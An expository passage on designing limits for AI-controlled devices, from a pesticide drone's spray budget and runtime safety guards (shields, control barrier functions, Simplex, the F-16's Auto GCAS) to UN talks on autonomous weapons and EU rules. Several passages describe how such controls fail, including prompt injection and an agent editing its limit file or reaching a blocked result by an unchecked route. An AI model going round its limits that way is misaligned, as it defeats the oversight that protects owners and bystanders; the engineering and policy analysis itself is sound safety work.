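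Designers can also restrict a device to outputs that people can reverse. A software agent might move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, or book only refundable tickets. This protects the owner only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Even then, reversing an output does not always reverse its effects. A bank can release a payment that its software wrongly blocked, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Some actuators, such as spray nozzles, cannot do their job with reversible outputs.

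For software agents, the most general kind of limit is a list of permitted actions. For example, an agent might be allowed only to search five suppliers' catalogues, compare prices and place orders under €200. Leaving an action off this list by mistake only makes the agent less useful, whereas leaving one off a list of forbidden actions allows the agent to take it. Stix and colleagues apply a similar, long-established principle from computer security to AI. This principle, called least privilege, is that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. In practice, one broad entry can make the list ineffective, because an agent that may "run a program" can do almost anything a computer can do.

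### Hardware, software and instructions

The same limit can sit in three different places, and its reliability depends heavily on which one the designer chooses.

A hardware limit might be a narrow section of hose that lets through no more than 2 litres a minute, whatever the drone's program commands. This lowers the drone's intrinsic variety. The limit can fail if the hose wears, the factory fits the wrong part, or an owner replaces it to finish sooner, but a mistake in the AI cannot widen the hose. Because hardware responds to very little, it is good at limiting how much a device does but poor at limiting where. The hose has the same maximum flow over a stream as over a row of beans.

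Software separate from the AI can enforce a limit on a device. For example, a small program could store a map of a stream, track a drone's position by satellite and keep the drone's valve shut within a set distance of the water. This fails if the map is out of date, the position is off by ten metres, the program has a bug or someone has set the distance too low. It also fails if the AI can change the file that stores the limit, or can get the same result in a way the program does not check. An agent with a web browser but no email tool may still be able to send messages from a webmail page. Checking outputs while the device runs also raises problems of speed and proof.

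The remaining option is to put the limit in the model's instructions, for example "never spray within 20 metres of water". Instructions are easy to write and can express limits that no valve or map can, such as "don't photograph people who look as if they want privacy". But every output remains available. The instruction lowers only the effective variety, and only while the model understands it, gives it priority over conflicting instructions and acts on it. An outsider may plant contrary instructions in a web page or message that the model reads (prompt injection). A model can also try to follow the instruction but misjudge its surroundings. If it mistakes a stream for a wet track, it won't keep its distance. An instruction alone is therefore too weak for a limit that protects someone's life.

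Layers help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the map-based lock fails on one flight in 1,000 and the instruction on one in 50. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 50,000. If the lock and the model both use the same camera image to find the stream, one error can defeat both layers, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000, the same as with the lock alone.

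### From an effect to a limit

So far, the rule for the drone has been to keep the nozzle shut near the stream. That is easy to enforce, but it leaves a strip of the field unsprayed. A designer could instead start from the spray's effect on the stream and ask how much spraying the stream can tolerate.

Suppose the stream tolerates 0.3 litres of spray, and 2% of what the drone sprays within 20 metres of the bank drifts into the water. Let T be the tolerated amount, d the fraction that drifts and r the rate of flow. The largest volume V that the drone may spray in the strip, and the longest time t for which it may spray there, are

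V = T / d = 0.3 / 0.02 = 15 litres

t = V / r = 15 / 2 = 7.5 minutes, at 2 litres a minute.

The calculation is simple, but its result is only as reliable as the numbers used. The figure of 0.3 litres is meaningless without a period of time. If the current carries the pesticide away overnight, the drone may be able to use its 15 litres every day. If the pesticide collects in the mud, 15 litres might have to last all season. A dry summer also reduces the flow that dilutes the pesticide. The word "tolerates" involves an unstated value judgement, since some insects may die at 0.3 litres and somebody has to decide that this is acceptable.

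The drift figure is just as uncertain, because it depends on the wind, the height of the drone and the size of the droplets. If drift varies between 1% and 5%, a limit based on an average of 2% will let too much into the stream on windy days. A limit based on the worst figure, 5%, would be 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 litres, or three minutes of spraying. Alternatively, the designer can keep the 2% figure and add the wind limit described above, so that the drone sprays only when drift is unlikely to exceed 2%.

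The next table takes a drone with a limit of 7.5 minutes per flight and changes one assumption at a time.

| What turns out differently | Sprayed in the strip | Reaches the water |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 litres | 0.3 litres |
| 4% of the spray drifts | 15 litres | 0.6 litres |
| A worn nozzle lets out 2.5 litres a minute | 18.75 litres | 0.38 litres |
| The timer restarts at each of two battery changes | 45 litres | 0.9 litres |
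| The drone sprays straight onto the stream | 15 litres | 15 litres |

The last row shows that the budget depends most on the assumption that spray reaches the water only by drifting. If the drone mistakes the stream for a track and sprays on it, d rises from 2% to 100%, and within nine seconds the stream receives as much spray as it can tolerate. So the drone still needs the rule that the nozzle stays shut over the water, in addition to the budget.

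Measuring litres instead of minutes would deal with the worn nozzle. Better still, the farmer could put only 15 litres in the tank before sending the drone to the strip. This would make the budget a hardware limit. Changing the battery can't reset that limit, but a helper can by refilling the tank, and the limit doesn't address the wind.

A more detailed model of the effect allows more work for the same harm. Suppose 5% of the spray drifts into the water from within 5 metres of the bank, but only 1% from between 5 and 20 metres. If the drone sprays a litres in the nearer strip and b litres in the farther one, the limit is

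0.05a + 0.01b ≤ 0.3.

The drone could then spray 2 litres close to the bank and 20 litres farther away, compared with 6 litres altogether under the worst-case limit. But the farmer has to trust two drift figures instead of one, and software that tracks which strip the drone is in. The calculation also assumes that nobody else is using up the stream's 0.3-litre allowance. Several farmers with identical drones might all assume this at once and together exceed the limit.

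### Limits in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing the same kinds of limits for weapons. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been drafting elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

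*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's provisional draft of 18 December, says that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself, so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. Someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

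This reasoning, like that in the stream example, starts with the effect and derives the limits from it. The draft prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. But it contains no numbers, and these would be harder to find than for pesticide because attacks vary much more than litres of spray. One attack may hit an empty radar station and the next a crowded building. A cap of three engagements limits the weapon to three mistakes, but not how many people each one kills.

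That makes the limit on types of targets especially important. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross comments on a draft from July, proposes restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how an army is using them. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a weapon whose operators listed it as a target in the morning could strike it when it is carrying children. In the terms of the drone example, the Red Cross prefers a limit whose assumptions, such as that a tank is a military object, stay true for as long as the device is running.

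The December draft restricted targets to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC complained that the July draft had dropped the restriction to objectives that are military by nature. The July draft also lacked the ban the ICRC wanted on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubted that anyone could use such weapons in realistic combat without a significant risk of attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Even so, it considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

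### What changed in the adopted text

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after further cuts. The December draft had urged states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture the day before adoption, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared "should" would weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

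IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced the removal of several more safeguards in the last hours of negotiations, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that American and Russian diplomats deleted wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. This account rests on anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate gave it some support a week later by complaining of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental last-minute changes from a few unnamed delegations, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

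If the account is right, the loss of "predictable and reliable" may matter more than it seems. A commander who limits a weapon to two hours and ten square kilometres relies on an estimate of what it will do within those limits, just as the farmer relies on the 2%. When a weapon behaves unpredictably, nobody can make that estimate, so the commander has to guess what limits to set.

The adopted text kept some of the structure. The chair said at the same meeting that it still requires control and human judgement, and specifies measures for exercising them. The rule on mission parameters was in the text on the last day, when Türkiye gave its interpretation. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the rule allows a weapon to act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, within parameters that a person has already authorised, and that nothing in the text requires constant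 direct human control. This interpretation is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's "boxed autonomy".

The group also rewrote its description of the weapons. In December, it described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Now the components need only be "operating together", and the system must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The chair stressed that only a system's capability counts, not its purpose or primary function. The description therefore depends on intrinsic variety, whereas limits on duration or area usually reduce effective variety. A weapon that meets the description still meets it when an army has set its software cautiously.

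The description still covers a weapon that is limited to a list of permitted target types. The chair distinguished between attackers who pick out a particular formation and attackers who specify a category, such as tanks, and let the weapon choose what to strike within it. The distinction is useful well beyond warfare, because it separates a person's choice of an output from their choice of a range of outputs.

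In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts the chair's claim that the new description means the same as the old one. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the December wording the station was not part of the weapon. In a network, a sensor may find the target for one attack and play no role in the next. Sari argues that such a sensor might now count as a component simply because it could contribute, and that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. This complicates control by design, because it is hard to limit the options of a device whose parts are not known until it acts.

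### The review conference of November 2026

By the day of adoption, more than 70 states had accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation. The decision was up to the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November.

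The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. It did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will wait until the drafting is complete to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Russia resisted binding rules the most. It holds that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Its delegate had said in September that human control matters but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France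 suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". China had called in September for a mandate acceptable to all.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Several leading supporters softened their position in the final hours because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

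The dispute is less about whether to limit these weapons in advance than about who sets the limits. Russia's position has some logic, since the right duration or area depends on the weapon and the place, and an army knows both better than a conference does. But the farmer also knows the field better than the water authority does, and few people would let the farmer alone decide how much pesticide the stream can take. People outside the army who bear the weapons' effects have the same interest in how long and over what area the weapons may operate. Until at least 2028, the new text gives them no binding limit beyond what the laws of war already require.

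### Machines that change as they learn

The EU already has a binding rule for ordinary machinery. Its 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines whose behaviour or logic is fully or partly "self-evolving" and which work with varying degrees of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe.

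A robot arm that packs glass jars, for example, may learn any grip from experience, but it may not learn to reach over the barrier for a jar on the next table. As with the rule on mission parameters in the weapons text, the device can learn within its limits but cannot change them.

The regulation's limit on movement space is much easier to enforce than its limit on tasks. A manufacturer can secure the movement space with mechanical stops, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. The limit on tasks depends on how the task is worded. "Packing glass jars" rules out far more than "handling goods", which rules out almost nothing, and the manufacturer largely writes the definition.

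## Checking every output while the device runs

A runtime guard is a separate, simpler component that checks each output before an actuator carries it out, and replaces the output if it is unsafe. Checking only whether a drone has already broken a rule against flying over the stream is not enough. If the drone is five metres from the bank and heading for the water at 8 metres per second, it has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time. A good guard therefore also predicts the drone's path, so that it acts while the drone still has room to brake.

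### Why the checker can be small

Telling thistles from beans takes a neural network with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can predict from those numbers what the network will do with a new picture. But a few lines of arithmetic can show whether the drone can stop before it reaches the bank, given its position, speed and braking power. Engineers can inspect every line and prove that the result is right, whereas proofs about neural networks are much harder to obtain.

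Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make this argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their guarantee depends on the guard and a model of the surroundings, and hardly at all on how the learning program works, so it holds on the first day of training, when the program is still choosing almost at random. A manufacturer can also replace the drone's weed-recognition software every month without proving the guard correct again.

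However, the guarantee covers only the rule the guard enforces. A guard that keeps the drone away from the stream does not protect the neighbour's privacy.

### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues call their guard a shield. They took the name and the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others on checking systems as they run. Engineers build a shield in four steps.

1. They write the safety rule in a formal language that can describe sequences of events, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".
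2. They write a rough model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each output. It can leave out a lot of detail, but it must not leave out anything that could really happen and that matters to the rule.
3. A computer treats the rule and the model as a game. The device chooses an output, and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The computer finds all the states from which the device can keep to the rule for ever, however the environment responds.
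4. While the device runs, the shield permits an output only if every possible response leads to one of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield derived from it prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

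If the valve opens at 93 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank will hold 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres when the valve can next close. If it opens at 94, the tank will hold 100 and may overflow. A simple alarm at 99 litres would go off too late to help. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank may lose 3 litres in that time.

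The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, even though somebody may be running a bath that would prevent an overflow, because it has to allow for every response in the model. But Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an output only if that output could lead to a breach in some environment that fits the model.

If a plumber fits a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, the model is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. The valve could open at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow before the valve could close.

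The other difficulty is computing power. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 47 works, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that shields of this kind suit only small problems with separate, countable states. An alternative, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, handles continuous motion but becomes infeasible for systems that take more than about four numbers to describe. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions already take six, so engineers have to simplify the drone's physics and add a margin for error to cover what they leave out.

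### Masking, replacing and projecting

Designers must also choose what a guard does when it detects an unsafe output. Suppose the drone's nozzle can be shut or spray 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 litres a minute. The wind is blowing towards the stream, so only the shut position and the slowest flow are safe, but the AI selects 2 litres a minute.

- With masking, the guard removes the three unsafe settings before the AI chooses. The AI picks between shut and 0.5.
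- With replacement, the AI proposes 2 and the guard substitutes a safe output. This can be a fixed fallback, such as shutting the nozzle, or a random choice among the safe settings.
- With projection, the AI proposes 2 and the guard substitutes the closest safe output, which is 0.5.

The closest safe output is not always the best one. If 0.5 litres a minute is too little to kill a thistle, spraying at that rate puts pesticide on the field for no benefit, and shutting the nozzle would be better. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the AI send a ranked list of outputs, such as 2 litres a minute, then shut, then 0.5 litres a minute. The guard carries out the first safe entry.

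Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in simulation on two tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding steady a drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and ran each ten times. The devices always stayed within the safety limits when any of the three methods was used, but without one, the learning programs still occasionally broke the limits, even after their performance had levelled off.

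Replacement did best on average at the drone task and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small rounding errors left its calculation without a solution. It also tended to move outputs only just inside the safe range, so a few bad proposals in a row left little margin. Masking is easy when a device has a short list of possible outputs, but Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general way to do it for outputs that vary continuously.

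These results are more useful for choosing between methods than for judging safety outside simulation. The simulated disturbances came from exactly the range that the guards assumed, so the perfect safety record mainly confirms the mathematics. Krasowski and colleagues point out that real-world applications are still few.

In the same experiments, subtracting a small penalty from the reward each time the guard stepped in during training gave the best performance, better than the average of the unguarded programs. Without a penalty, a program may never learn to avoid unsafe outputs, because the guard always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even a program trained with penalties may keep proposing unsafe outputs, so the guard has to stay on after training. For example, a farmer's drone may fly faultlessly all summer only because its guard corrects it, and it could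 become unsafe if the farmer then disabled the guard.

### Control barrier functions

Shields treat the world as a set of separate states. For a device that moves smoothly, engineers often use a control barrier function instead, which turns a safety rule into a limit on how fast the device may approach danger. The limit gets stricter as the device gets closer.

The function, h, measures how much safety remains. It must be positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the drone, h can be the distance in metres to a boundary along the bank.

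In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in its safe region if h never falls when it is at zero. That is correct, but it amounts to telling the drone to stop dead at the boundary. Some later versions required that h never fall anywhere, which would mean that the drone could never get any closer to the stream than it already was. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out a condition between the two. In its simplest form it is

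dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The distance may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left.

With α = 0.5 per second and 10 metres left, dh/dt must be at least −5, so the drone may approach the boundary at no more than 5 metres per second. At 4 metres the cap is 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre it is 0.5. A drone that started 10 metres away and always flew at the cap would be 3.7 metres from the boundary after two seconds and 1.4 metres after four, and would never reach it. A larger α lets the drone fly faster for longer but requires it to brake harder.

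The condition also requires the drone to return if it leaves the safe region. If a gust pushes it 2 metres past the boundary, h is −2 and dh/dt must be at least 1, so the drone has to fly back at 1 metre per second or more. Ames and colleagues consider this important in practice because noise and modelling errors can push any real system out of its safe region.

The guard must allow for position errors. If satellite positioning puts the drone 10 metres from the boundary but may be wrong by up to 3 metres, the drone may be only 7 metres away. The guard has to assume the worst case, so the speed cap falls to 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 metres per second. When the measured distance is 3 metres, the cap is zero, so the drone will not deliberately enter the last 3 metres of its permitted area. More accurate positioning would narrow the strip that the farmer loses.

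The calculation so far assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly. A drone with a full tank that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop from a speed of 5 metres per second. It could be flying exactly at the cap with 10 metres left and still end up over the water. A designer can prevent this by choosing a smaller α, or by redefining h as the distance that would remain after braking as hard as possible. In general, h has to reflect what the actuators can do, and a suitable h is hard to find for complicated machines or for surroundings with moving obstacles.

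The guard then has to turn the condition into an output. It solves a small optimisation problem many times a second: among all the outputs that satisfy the condition, find the one closest to what the AI proposed. In symbols, if k is the proposed output and u the one that the drone carries out, the guard minimises

½‖u − k‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose the AI proposes flying at 8 metres per second towards the stream and 3 along the bank, and the cap on speed towards the stream is 5. The guard reduces the first figure to 5 and leaves the second unchanged. If the AI had proposed 4 towards the stream, the guard would have changed nothing. This is projection, and for a wide class of machines it is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Engineers have used it in drones, cars, walking robots and groups of robots.

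A guard that makes only the smallest change needed for safety can leave a device stuck. If the drone's target lies directly behind a tree, the AI may keep proposing to fly straight ahead, and the guard will keep cutting the forward speed until the drone stops in front of the trunk. It then hovers there safely, but does no work, until the battery runs low. The title of one paper, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), states the general problem, which is that the optimisation can create unwanted resting points where the system settles.

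### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex design switches between two complete controllers instead of adjusting the AI's outputs one by one. The AI normally controls the device. The second controller is much simpler and much worse at the job, but engineers have verified that it keeps the device safe. On the drone, it might only be able to brake, climb and hover. A monitor checks whether the second controller could still recover if the AI stayed in charge until the next check. If not, the monitor immediately switches to the second controller. Engineers call this whole approach runtime assurance.

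Timing is everything here. Suppose the drone's top speed is v = 6 metres per second, it can brake at b = 2 metres per second squared, half a second (τ) can pass between a dangerous output and the start of braking, and its position may be wrong by e = 3 metres. The monitor must hand over no later than

v²/2b + vτ + e = 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 metres

from the boundary. Only 9 of those metres are for braking. The other 6 are there because of delay and uncertainty.

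Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If it regained control as soon as the drone was 15.1 metres from the stream, it might fly straight back, and the two controllers would keep alternating. A good monitor waits until the drone is well clear of the stream before returning control.

Handing over to a failsafe controller suits fast machines because the guard does not need to work out every safe output. Krasowski and colleagues class this switch as a kind of replacement and consider it the only feasible option when there is no time for that calculation. They also describe a version in which the guard always has a complete backup plan ready. It accepts a new output only if it can find a plan that would bring the device to a safe place afterwards. Otherwise, the device follows the last plan the guard found.

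### The F-16's automatic recovery

The guard of this type with the best record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It checks a human pilot instead of an AI, but the structure is the same.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the ground, an autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear, according to DefenceTalk. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, and otherwise gets control back once the aircraft is on a safe path.

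Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from above three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor called "recover" over the radio. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. An approval gate or a veto window would have been useless, because the only person in the cockpit was unconscious.

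Before entering service, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. It has since saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet.

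Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, when installation of the system had just begun.

A count of saves is limited evidence. It comes from the organisations that built and bought the system, and it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries that nobody needed. Comparing crashes per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system would be a better test. But a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash without the system, so many of the 12 saves are hard to dismiss.

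The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, for example by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Their second was that it not interfere with normal flying, including low-level flights and close formations. Preventing collisions came third. Putting non-interference ahead of preventing collisions makes sense because pilots would have a good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting attack runs. This ranking also explains why the recovery starts at the last instant.

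The ground is easier to avoid than most hazards because it doesn't move, the system can carry a map of it, and climbing is nearly always a safe way out. Other aircraft are harder to avoid, as the Air Force's experience shows. Wetsig reports in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that a combined system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions did well in flight tests in 2017, but then stalled because the aircraft had no suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions.

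### Guards on robots that learn

Recent trials have put guards on robots whose behaviour comes from machine learning. These guards have a harder task than the F-16's, because the robots perceive their surroundings mainly through cameras and have no map.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested guards on a robot arm handling a bag that could spill. No simple formula describes how close a bag is to spilling, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate h. Without a guard, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A guard that switched abruptly between allowing and overriding the robot's outputs kept the bag lowest, but hardly let the arm move it along the table. The researchers then compared guards on a learned control program, running 20 trials from each of three starting conditions. A smoother guard based on a barrier function removed the unsafe behaviour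 and still allowed the robot to do its task. But from one starting condition, the guard's corrections sometimes pushed the robot into situations unlike any in its training, and the robot succeeded less often.

A correction that is safe in itself can leave any learned controller in a situation it has never encountered, where its next proposals are likely to be worse and the guard has to intervene more.

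*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested a guard that used only an ordinary camera on a small wheeled robot moving among obstacles, some of them moving too. The researchers trained the guard entirely in simulation, then ran 180 episodes in the real world, ten for each combination of control program, guard setting and place. With the guard, the robot collided less often, stayed farther from obstacles and reached its goal more often. Each check took 9.2 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels less than a centimetre.

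The improvement across different control programs is encouraging, but ten episodes are very few for a safety claim. A robot that collides in one of every ten runs on average would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs without a collision.

Researchers are also adding guards to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one guard, by Hu and colleagues, that enforces geometric rules against collisions, and another, by Brunke and colleagues, that enforces rules about meaning, which could include a rule against holding a full glass above a laptop. Neither guard requires changing the model. *Your Model Already Knows* proposes a guard guided by the model's own attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output. This saves effort, but if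 the model's attention misses a child, the guard may miss the child too.

These trials weaken the original case for runtime guards, which was that engineers can verify a guard because it is small and simple. A neural network that estimates h from camera images is neither. It may still reduce accidents a great deal, as it apparently did for the wheeled robot, but it lacks the proof of safety that the water-tank shield provides.

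Software agents raise the same problem. For a shopping agent, h can be the money left in its budget, and a guard with a few lines of code can refuse any order that would make h negative. A guard can also check that an email goes only to approved addresses, but nobody has a formula for how close the email is to making a false promise. A second AI model could judge the email, but that guard would be as hard to verify as the agent.

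### What every guard assumes

Each of these designs comes with a proof or a strong argument that it works, provided that certain assumptions hold.

The first concerns the sensors. Krasowski and colleagues stress that a guard can judge safety only if its observations are accurate to within known error bounds, so engineers have to verify the perception system as well. If the guard uses the same camera as the AI, the camera's errors affect both. The drone's speed cap of 3.5 metres per second allows for a position error of 3 metres. If trees along the bank block the satellite signal and the error grows to 10 metres, the drone may already be at the boundary when the guard calculates that it is 10 metres away.

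The model of the environment must cover everything relevant that can happen. For a drone, this includes the strongest gust, the weight of a full tank and the weakest state of the battery. An absolute guarantee is impossible if the disturbances have no upper limit. Other people are especially hard to model, so engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee, which doesn't count harm as a failure if somebody else made it unavoidable. For example, a drone that is hovering when a cyclist rides into it still meets this guarantee, even if the cyclist is hurt.

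Sensors take time to deliver a reading, the guard takes time to check it, and motors and valves take time to respond. This delay uses up safety margin in proportion to the device's speed. In the Simplex example, the half-second delay uses up 3 metres at 6 metres per second and would use up 10 metres at 20 metres per second.

Finally, the device must always have a safe fallback. The proofs work one step at a time, and they rely on the device starting in a safe state and on every permitted output leading to a state where at least one safe output is available. They no longer apply if a farmer switches on the drone in the forbidden strip, because it then starts in an unsafe state, or if a motor fails when the fallback is to hover. Hovering also requires battery charge, landing requires clear ground, and stopping is itself harmful for some devices.

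Designers can allow for all of this with larger margins, but these limit what the device can do. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case of a car that stays at the side of the road for ever because that is the only action its guard can prove safe.

### Article 15 and recital 75 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires this kind of protection in general terms. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its developers must also limit the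 risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Article 15 belongs to the same set of requirements as Article 14 and follows the same postponed timetable.

*Recital 75* of the EU AI Act gives, as an example, mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. This is close to a Simplex design, which has a monitor, a boundary and a fallback. A drone that lands when it loses its satellite signal would fit the description.

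However, recitals help interpret a law but impose no duties of their own, and this one mentions fail-safe plans only as an example. Neither text requires a separate guard, a proof or a maximum failure rate. A manufacturer could argue that thorough testing makes the AI appropriately robust without a guard. That argument would be weak for a spraying drone, because a guard for its position is cheap to build and engineers know how to verify one.

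Interruption also suits some devices better than others. The F-16's system saves the pilot by flying the aircraft, so a mechanism that only interrupted the system would kill the pilot. An insulin pump also needs something more careful than an off switch. Hiring software can be interrupted safely enough, but it is not clear what would trigger the interruption. The recital warns of harm to fundamental rights from biased outputs, but each rejection may look acceptable on its own, as with the refusals to students.

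## Proving and testing a device before it is used

A runtime guard limits the damage when a device's program makes a mistake, but before the device is used, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Manufacturers can support that decision with mathematical proofs or tests. They often describe the result as "robustness", a word that covers several claims that each need different evidence.

### What "robust" can mean

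Sometimes the claim is that small changes in the input do not alter the output. If the drone's neural network recognises the stream in a picture, it should still recognise it when every pixel is slightly lighter or darker. Researchers can settle this mathematically for a given picture because they can state exactly which changes count as small. They call this certified robustness when they have proved that no change below a stated size alters the output.

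A manufacturer may instead mean that the drone performs well in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog after training on clear days. Nobody has a formula that describes every possible picture of a foggy stream, so there is usually nothing precise to prove. The manufacturer has to test the drone in fog, and those tests do little to predict how it will behave in snow.

Robustness can also mean that the whole system stays safe when a part fails. Engineers test this by disabling parts on purpose. They also draw fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Suppose the drone sprays the stream if the camera misses the water (1 flight in 100) and the map-based lock fails too (1 in 1,000), or if the valve sticks open over the bank (1 in 20,000). If the failures are independent, the risk per flight is roughly

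1/100 × 1/1,000 + 1/20,000 = 6 in 100,000.

The valve accounts for five of those six, so a better valve would help far more than a better camera. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests using different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, so that their failures are more likely to be independent.

Evidence for one of these claims does not prove the others. For example, a proof that tiny changes in brightness will not alter how a device reads a picture does not cover a raindrop on the lens or a stuck valve.

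### Proving a property of a neural network

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output should have throughout it. Software called a verifier then looks for a proof that the property always holds, or for a counterexample, an input in the region for which it fails. If the verifier finds neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

A very small network shows how this works. Its input is the drone's distance d, in metres, from the edge of a no-spray strip, and its output is the nozzle's flow in litres a minute. In between are two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

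a = max(0, 0.2d)

b = max(0, 0.2d − 2)

flow = a − b

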